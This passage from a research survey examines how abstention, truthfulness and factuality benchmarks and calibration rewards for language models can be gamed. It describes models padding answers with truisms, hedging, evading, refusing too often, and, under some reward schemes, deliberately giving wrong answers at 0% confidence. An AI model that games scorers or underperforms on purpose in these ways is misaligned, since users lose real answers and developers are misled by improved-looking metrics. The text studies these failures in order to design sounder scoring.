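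A full risk-coverage curve is harder to game than a single point, because a developer who quotes only the risk can lower it by answering fewer questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports both risk and coverage for a prompting method in which a model lists the facts it needs, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold. Across eleven models and 817 multiple-choice questions, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% cut coverage (the share of questions answered) from 94.5% to 87.6% and selective risk (the error rate on those answers) from 11.5% to 10.3%. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models answered every question and got 13.1% wrong.

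At the 90% setting, the method removes wrong answers on about 4.2% of all questions, but also right answers on about 8.3%. It therefore improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the credit for a right one.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, directly measure whether a model abstains on the right questions. After each abstention, they ask the model for its best guess. The score is the share of errors the model withheld plus the share of correct answers it gave, minus 1. In the running example, skipping the hardest group withholds 24 of the 40 errors and keeps 54 of the 60 correct answers, for a score of 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. Answering everything and never answering both score 0.

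This is a useful diagnostic but would make a poor target, because a model could make every abstention look justified by deliberately giving wrong best guesses after abstaining. In the example, this would raise its result from 0.5 to 0.65.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests will not change much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They examined ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards as of mid-2025. Only WildBench, which has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, an "I don't know" might be graded as unhelpful and get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

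They propose rescoring existing benchmarks with "open rubrics". Each question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. The same benchmark can also test a model at several thresholds.

Two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA show the difference that credit for not answering can make. When the prompt stated no rubric, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test was therefore a result of its caution.

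The main experiment tested whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell gives the average score without the method and then with it.

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
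|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers plain accuracy for all four models, so a developer who competes on accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it raises the score everywhere, but the comparison at L = 0 is slightly generous. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers used a different method that picks the better of the two answers.

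The second column also shows that a penalty is enough to make the method worthwhile even if the model is not told about it. The open rubric tells the model about the penalty, so it can adjust. Without the method, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models did not adjust enough to the stated penalty. When it was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the extra method, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

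### Models that ignore the penalty

An earlier experiment found that models barely adjusted to the penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong one, and get 0 for "I don't know". At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

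The models hardly ever abstained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, whatever the penalty. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. On one maths problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that the safest response was "I don't know", then gave a wrong number.

Penalties changed the models' behavior more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge uncertainty when a question is hard, but not when the stakes are high.

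Difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues, whose models abstained more at higher thresholds in all cases but one. SimpleQA was designed to be hard, while most models in the earlier experiment answered 85% to 96% of the school maths questions correctly. The later experiment also used newer models.

The wording may matter too, since one team announced a penalty for errors and the other a reward for abstaining. Zong and colleagues varied both with GPT-5 mini on questions about mostly obscure facts. The model withheld 48% of its wrong answers when the penalty was 1 and 47% when it was 100. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. Neither response was rational. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model should always abstain, yet it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right. Wording probably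 isn't the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small test that announced penalties instead.

### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that prompts cannot undo training that rewards any answer over none, so they changed the reward. Standard reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained six versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with values of L from 0 to 20, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth.

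The model trained without a penalty answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced errors to 2% or 3%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on about 90% of all puzzles for part of training, then resumed answering most of the easy ones.

With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering. It could have scored higher by answering some questions, since the version trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 under a penalty of 20, and not answering scores 0. A likely cause is an extra penalty for badly formatted or unfinished responses. About 40% of responses ran over the length limit at the start of training, and each would have lost 30 points. A model that stops answering also stops discovering which answers would have earned a reward, so training can teach it never to answer even when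 the penalty sets the right threshold.

Each trained version has a single threshold built in, so the researchers also combined the versions in a cascade. The most cautious version gets the question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the next version, and the version trained without a penalty comes last. The cascade got 88% of the puzzles right with an average of 2.2 attempts. The stage at which an answer appears also roughly indicates how reliable it is, much as a series of thresholds sorts beliefs into bands.

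Asking the model trained at a penalty of 1 repeatedly until it answered, up to 64 times, raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. Roughly four in five of the additional answers were right, well above the 50% threshold for answering at that penalty. The first abstentions were therefore too cautious, unless the additional attempts helped by giving the model more time to reason.

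These results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle with clear-cut solutions. They show that a penalty in training can lead a model to abstain selectively, which a warning in the prompt mostly failed to do. Results may differ for larger models and for questions with less clear-cut answers.

### The case for leaving the penalty unstated

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before it answers. Closed rubrics, which do not state the scoring, are closer to this ordinary use, and Kalai and colleagues accept that as an advantage. A model could do well on open rubrics by following the stated threshold and still bluff in conversation when no threshold is given. It might even learn to treat a stated rubric as a sign that it is being tested.

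The right threshold also depends on the question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. A closed test with a suitable penalty for each question could measure whether a model works out the stakes for itself, whereas an open rubric gives it the stakes. But someone has to set those penalties. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

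## Vague and evasive answers in truthfulness benchmarks

Besides answering directly or abstaining, a model that writes free text can qualify a claim, give a decade instead of a year, change the subject, or pad the answer with undisputed facts. If the scorer only checks for false statements, all of these are less likely to be penalized than a direct answer, and a refusal is never penalized.

### TruthfulQA and "I have no comment"

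*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful even if the model could have given the right answer. A model that gave this reply to every question would score 100% for truthfulness, compared with 94% for a human participant.

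The early results show how much caution alone could raise the truth score. With the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 20% of the questions. When it was prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, it was truthful on 58%. The share of its answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. A version of UnifiedQA with about 3,000 times fewer parameters also scored 58% for truth, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative.

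Lin and colleagues had expected this problem, so they also graded how informative each answer was. These are some of their grades for truthfulness and informativeness, with the product of the two.

| Answer | Truth | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer, true | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think...", true | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vague but true | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
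| "I'm not sure, but I think...", false | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| "I have no comment" (answerable question) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Full answer, false | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

One combined score is the share of answers that get at least 0.5 on both grades. Refusing an answerable question and answering it falsely then both earn zero, so a model scores best by always guessing, as it does under plain accuracy.

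Another combined score averages the products. A model that believes its answer is right with probability p expects a score of p for stating it plainly and 0.14 + 0.42p for qualifying it. To maximize its expected score, it should answer plainly when p is above about 24%, qualify its answer when p is between 14% and 24%, and give a vague truth when p is lower. Refusing an answerable question is never the best choice, so adding informativeness removes the reward for silence, but it also rewards guessing again.

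Researchers still use the TruthfulQA questions, though not always to measure truthfulness. Some use a multiple-choice version, which compares the likelihoods of fixed reference answers, so the model cannot write an evasive one. Ren and colleagues note that larger models originally did worse on TruthfulQA but that the largest models now do better. They regard it mostly as a test of accuracy. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, turned 100 of the questions into a test of abstention. The prompt supplies no evidence, and any answer counts as a hallucination, even a correct one. GPT-4o got a perfect score by following an instruction to abstain.

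### Checking an answer claim by claim

A single grade suits a one-sentence answer, but a biography may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information. They then check every fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The score for a text is its factual precision:

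precision = facts the source supports / all facts in the text

A model's FActScore is the average precision over the prompts it answers. SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, works similarly but checks claims against web search results. LongFact, a question set released with SAFE, calls for answers several paragraphs long.

The running example can stand for 100 claims that a model could make about a person. If the model makes all of them, its precision is 0.60. Dropping the 30 most doubtful claims raises precision to 0.77, and keeping only the 40 safest raises it to 0.90, but the reader then learns 36 true facts instead of 60.

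Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by saying less or by abstaining. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies in their test, while the older InstructGPT declined almost none. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%. Counting refusals as zero would have lowered these scores to 50.0% and 42.3%, halving ChatGPT's lead. A model could gain by refusing obscure subjects and stopping early, because ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all the models made more errors later in a text.

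### Trivial and repeated claims

FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so obvious facts count as much as hard ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the equal weighting.

They trained two small models to exploit this. One version of each model writes trivial statements, and another repeats easy facts in new words. They also built a filter, Core, to stop both tactics. These are the precision scores for biographies.

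| Model and style | FActScore | With Core | SAFE | With Core |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, easily outscored Mistral's normal biographies by generating trivia. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, presumably because it only helps when a model can produce a correct fact to repeat.

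Core filters the claims after a text is split into them and before they are checked. It starts from a list of things that are true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists, and discards claims that follow from them. If one of the remaining claims implies another, Core keeps only one of the two. It chooses the most informative set, counting a claim as more informative the less likely it is given the list. This also catches a model that lists every possibility. A text that says a coin landed heads and also says it landed tails would normally get half its claims right. Core keeps the combined claim that it landed both ways, which is false.

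In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half the correct claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted texts got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

However, Core does not address omission. If the 100 claims in the running example are all distinct and informative, Core keeps every one, and dropping the doubtful ones still raises precision to 0.90. Checking claims separately also does not show whether they belong together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about the ambiguous name Dick Hanley that gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it, although the paragraph as a whole misleads the reader.

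### Length terms and recall targets

Scorers can discourage omission by setting a target of K true claims. Recall is then the number of true claims divided by K, capped here at 1, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These are approximate scores for the running example at two values of K.

| Claims made | True claims | Precision | F1, K = 30 | F1, K = 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
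| All 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All but the 30 most doubtful | 54 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| The 40 safest | 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| The 40 safest and 24 truisms | 60 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A recall target of 60 makes it worthwhile to include claims with a 60% chance of being true, but a target of 30 does not, because the safest claims already meet it. Padding scores higher than every honest strategy in the table whatever the target, so a recall target needs to be combined with something like Core.

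The target number of claims is hard to set. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that a common choice, the median number of claims in answers to the same dataset, is a poor estimate of how much there is to say. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning on several combinations of rewards. The detail reward grows with the number of supported claims, and the relevance reward depends on whether a language model rates the answer above the original model's. A stronger model judged the answers for the final win rates.

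| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The detail reward improved both factual measures but made the answers worse. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were hard to find. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

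Adding the relevance reward reversed most of the damage but slightly reduced precision. Chen and colleagues did not have people check these results, so a model could also have learned to write answers that the automated judges score highly, regardless of their quality.

Rewarding coverage alone has the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) studied rewards that check how many items on a list an answer covers. Models trained this way wrote longer answers with more unnecessary and false content, and on one set of medical questions they won 10.6% of comparisons with the original model. A reward that also required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct raised the win rate to 68.0%, with similar coverage.

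Some developers penalize length to discourage padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a length penalty with a checklist of facts and a reward for general quality. Without something like the checklist or quality reward, a length penalty would encourage models to say less, as rewarding precision does.

As a baseline, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a stricter reward that penalises an answer for any factual error. If the 40 safest claims in the example are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. An answer with only one of these claims has a 90% chance of avoiding the penalty, and an empty answer always avoids it. The training also keeps the model close to its starting version, which limits how far it can move towards saying nothing.

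A scorer can avoid rewarding padding or omission by naming the required facts in advance. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an overview that includes three particular facts about a subject, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct fact earns a point, and a missing one counts as wrong, so truisms earn nothing. But a wrong guess scores the same as an omission. Declining the whole question earns one point, so a model does better on average by answering if its expected number of correct facts is more than one.

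### Evasion in the MASK benchmark

Evasion can also raise a model's score on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the share of lies, and they do not count a response as a lie if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief about it. A model that never took a position would score 100%. Phrases such as "some people say" count as taking no position, and the benchmark does not test for deception by omission.

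Their full results also give the share of responses that were explicitly honest.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Honesty score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score of the models tested but the lowest rate of explicit honesty. It probably lacked a consistent belief in many cases, since small models fail the consistency checks more often. When Ren and colleagues excluded such cases, models trained with more computation still tended to have lower honesty scores, though the correlation was weaker.

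Evasion can reasonably be distinguished from lying, because someone who declines to comment has not asserted anything false. But a single score doesn't show whether an improvement comes from more honest answers or from fewer answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B raised its share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. For the same model, Ren and colleagues found 24.7% explicitly honest responses and 44.9% lies, which gives an honesty score of 55.1% when every response that isn't a lie is counted. The 53.6% baseline is much closer to 55.1% than to 24.7%, so it probably includes evasions, and some of the improvement may be evasion too.

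### Four kinds of hedge

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened. The model assigns a probability of 60% to 1937, 30% to 1936, and 10% to the other years in the 1930s combined. A simple rule-based grader searches the answer for the correct year, and a model-based grader checks it for false statements. These are the chances that each grader accepts the answer.

| Answer | Kind of hedge | Search for the year | Check for falsehoods |
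|---|---|---:|---:|
| "1937" | None | 60% | 60% |
| "I think it was 1937" | Qualifier | 60% | 60% to 100% |
| "1936 or 1937" | Alternatives | 90% | 90% |
| "In the 1930s" | Coarser number | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know" | Refusal | 0% | 100% |

A qualifier doesn't affect the search, but its effect on a model-based grader is hard to predict. The grader may judge whether the year is correct, or it may treat the sentence as a true report of what the model thinks. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to grade TruthfulQA answers and found that it tended to misjudge qualified ones, marking some true answers false.

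Listing alternatives gets past both the search and the claim checker, unless the grader requires one final answer or splits the alternatives into separate claims. A less precise number fails the search but is the safest way to pass a claim checker while still appearing to answer. Short-answer benchmarks can grade such a number separately as "partially correct".

How a refusal is scored depends on whether the grader recognises it. Hintsanen's rule counts only responses that begin with "abstain" as refusals, so "I don't know" would be scored as a hallucination.

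Developers have begun to guard against hedging during training. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a model that learns to write image captions from a judge's comparison of claims. To stop the model from gaming the judge, the training program searches each caption for hedging phrases and "A or B" patterns. It allows one per 90 words, and each extra one cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges cut it by about 39% in total.

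Penalising a list of hedging phrases is easy and probably works against those phrases. But it penalises justified doubt as much as evasion, and a model could still avoid the penalty by using vaguer nouns and numbers.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

A better approach is to score what a reader learns from the text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The examiner gives the reader a question, asks for a probability for each possible answer, and applies a proper score to those probabilities.

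In the bridge example, a trusting reader might turn each answer into a forecast. If the model's beliefs are accurate, the reader's expected log losses are as follows.

| Answer | Reader's forecast | Log loss |
|---|---|---:|
| "60% 1937, 30% 1936, otherwise another year in the 1930s" | The same as the model's belief | 1.11 |
| "1936 or 1937" | 45% each, 10% for the rest of the decade | 1.16 |
| "In the 1930s" | 10% for each year | 2.30 |
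| "1937" | 99%, 1% for the rest of the decade | 2.73 |
| "I don't know" | 1% for each year of the century | 4.61 |

Hedging now lowers the loss only when the model is actually uncertain. If the model were 99% sure of 1937, the plain answer would have a loss of about 0.08, while "in the 1930s" would still have a loss of 2.30. A refusal has the highest loss in the table because it conveys none of what the model knows.

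Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, they sampled many paragraphs on a topic, had another model summarise them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to imitate the summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning, with the logarithmic score of a reader's forecast as the reward.

Readers of the resulting paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and simulated readers on science questions. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the model had not simply learned to report its average accuracy.

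The method's weak point is its reliance on a simulated reader. Asking people during training would be too slow, so Band and colleagues used one language model to list the possible answers in the text and another to give each a probability. The proper score then rewards whatever wording leads these models to the right forecast. If the models treated "fairly sure" as 60% and people took it to mean 80%, the best-scoring text would make people overconfident.

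Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalising the model for moving far from its starting version. In their tests, human and simulated readers gave closely matching results. But they told both to ignore what they already knew about the answer, which people outside an experiment would not do.

People also differ in how they understand words such as "likely", so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a confidence expression as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number. It lists only common expressions and leaves scoring for particular audiences to future work.

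The method also depends on which questions the examiner asks. In training, each paragraph came with one trivia question, so training did not penalize vagueness in claims that had no bearing on that question. When Band and colleagues later checked biographies claim by claim, a version that had learned only from the summaries was more accurate than the model trained for factual accuracy. They attribute its higher accuracy to its tendency to make less precise claims.

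## Training language models on proper scores

Band and colleagues based a training reward on a reader's forecast. A simpler method is to have a model state the probability that its own answer is right, score that probability with a proper scoring rule, and use the score as the reward. But the proof that honest reports score best assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. Here the model can affect whether its answer is right, because it chooses the answer.

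### Why a proper score alone rewards wrong answers

Suppose the reward is minus the Brier loss. A model that gives an answer with probability p of being right, and reports p honestly, expects a reward of

−p(1 − p)

If a model states its confidence accurately, its expected reward under the Brier score is −0.24 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and −0.09 for one that is 90% likely. The reward reaches its maximum of zero only when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model needs knowledge to be certain that it is right, but any model can earn the maximum by writing "Unknown" or gibberish, which is sure to be wrong, and stating 0% confidence.

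Honest effort averages −0.156 on the 100-question test, while deliberate failure scores 0. The model that fails on purpose is also perfectly calibrated, and its reports are honest because it believes its answers are wrong.

Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive. The expected reward for an honest report becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p. The model now does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its actual confidence. The three groups in the example earn 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04 per question, and a deliberately wrong answer still earns 0.

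### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on this combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They proved that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The same holds for other proper scores if their losses are bounded and the bonus for a right answer is large enough.

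They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. These are the results on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and the average ECE on six other datasets.

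| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier loss | AUROC | ECE on new datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Brier only, answer protected | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness gave nearly 100% confidence every time, so its Brier loss was about equal to its share of wrong answers. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. As predicted, training on the Brier reward alone led to empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, even though the starting model could already answer the questions.

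In the fourth row, the Brier reward could change the analysis and the confidence but not the reasoning or the answer. This prevented the collapse, and the ECE was low, at 0.08, but this version had apparently learned little more than its average accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.53, and its Brier loss of 0.24 was almost the same as the 0.236 that a model with 62% accuracy would get by always reporting 62% confidence. RLCR's confidence reports were more informative, though its Brier loss of 0.21 was not far below 0.236.

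Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards of this kind are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

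- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Honest reports have the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward for an honest report rises with the chance of being right.

The first condition follows from the second. A pure Brier reward fails only the third condition, called best effort.

Their theorem reduces these conditions to a short test. If reporting c = p maximizes the expected reward, the derivative of that reward with respect to c is zero there, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c must therefore be equal at every c. Their common value must also never be positive, which ensures that f rises and g falls. For the Brier score, this value is −2 everywhere.

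For best effort, consider the expected reward for honesty, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Its slope is f(p) − g(p), because the terms from changing the report cancel. It therefore never falls as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same stated confidence. The gap between f and g is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that

f(0) ≥ g(0)

When a model reports zero confidence, a correct answer must not earn less than a wrong one. The Brier reward alone doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives the correct answer −1 and the wrong one 0. RLCR adds one point for a correct answer, which is just enough to make the two rewards equal.

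A developer who wants better calibration might give the Brier term more weight. Any weight above 1 fails the test. With a weight of 2, honesty earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model in the running example expects 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12 on each question in its hardest group if it tries its best. If it gives a wrong answer on purpose and reports 0%, it gets 0. The table compares this with other rewards.

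| Reward | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.2 | Wrong on purpose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brier only | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness + log | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.30 | 0 |

Under the doubled Brier reward, the best strategy is to answer the two easier groups properly and deliberately fail the hardest one. This raises the average reward from 0.288 to 0.324 but lowers the number of right answers from 60 to 54. The usual measures of confidence all improve. The Brier loss falls from 0.156 to 0.108, the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.90, and the expected ECE falls from about 0.054 to 0.037. A developer who watched only these measures would think the model had become better at estimating whether its answers are right.

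### Deliberate wrong answers in practice

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small models. The table gives the accuracy of their main model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on two sets of maths problems and on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
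| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

On HotpotQA, the doubled Brier reward reduced accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. Near the end of training, the researchers sampled eight responses to each question. The model answered one question all eight times, each with about 70% confidence. On another, it gave a real answer twice, with 60% and 70% confidence, and wrote something like "Unknown" with 0% confidence the other six times.

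The maths results fit the theory less well. On the hard BigMath problems the model was right only a third of the time, so it could have gained by failing many of them on purpose, but its accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath it stopped answering altogether, even on easier problems that the correctness-only version got right 53% of the time. One possible reason is that a model is less accurate early in training, so giving up can raise its score on problems it would later have learned to solve.

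The following results on the modified HotpotQA questions, from Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B, show how hard this failure could be to notice.

| Reward | Accuracy | Brier loss | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 39.8% | 0.582 | 0.52 | 0.586 |
| Correctness + Brier | 41.9% | 0.212 | 0.73 | 0.074 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 29.8% | 0.124 | 0.90 | 0.108 |

The doubled reward gave the best Brier loss and AUROC of the three, but accuracy was 12 points lower than with RLCR's reward. An automated judge found that the model declined to answer 43% of the questions, up from 2%. Accuracy minus Brier loss is the RLCR reward, and this combined figure does rank the versions correctly, at 0.207 against 0.175.

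### Repairing the logarithmic reward

A logarithmic reward can't pass the test when confidence can range all the way from 0 to 1. The loss on a right answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches 0, so no finite bonus can make up for it. Tan and colleagues suggest clipping the reported confidence to fix this.

The right weight for the logarithmic term depends on the clipping limit. In the experiments, the lowest confidence the model could report was 1/202, or about 0.5%. At that confidence, the log loss is about 5.3 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. One point for correctness offsets this difference only if the log term's weight is at most about 0.19. The last row of the Qwen table used this weight, and accuracy stayed close to the correctness-only version's. The row above it used the same clipping limit but a weight of 1, and the model still learned to fail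 on purpose. With a weight of 1, the lowest allowed confidence would have to be about 27% for the correctness point to offset the difference in log loss.

Damani and colleagues also tried a full-weight log reward. In a toy task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the log reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. With the Brier reward, it kept predicting and was right 34% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the log reward didn't lead the model to give invalid answers, and accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR. The log reward also didn't hurt Gemma's accuracy. Whether a model learns to give invalid answers therefore seems to depend on the model and the questions as well as on the reward.

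### Rewards built from abstention thresholds

The threshold games described earlier also lead to the same reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one model that could adjust when it abstains to match any user's confidence threshold, a property they call behavioural calibration.

Wu and colleagues first tried the direct method, giving each training question a random threshold and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The model learned to refuse more often, but the stated threshold had little effect on its refusals. It refused too often even when the threshold was zero and wrong answers had no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. A threshold of 99% carries a penalty of 99 points, so a few such questions could outweigh many ordinary ones.

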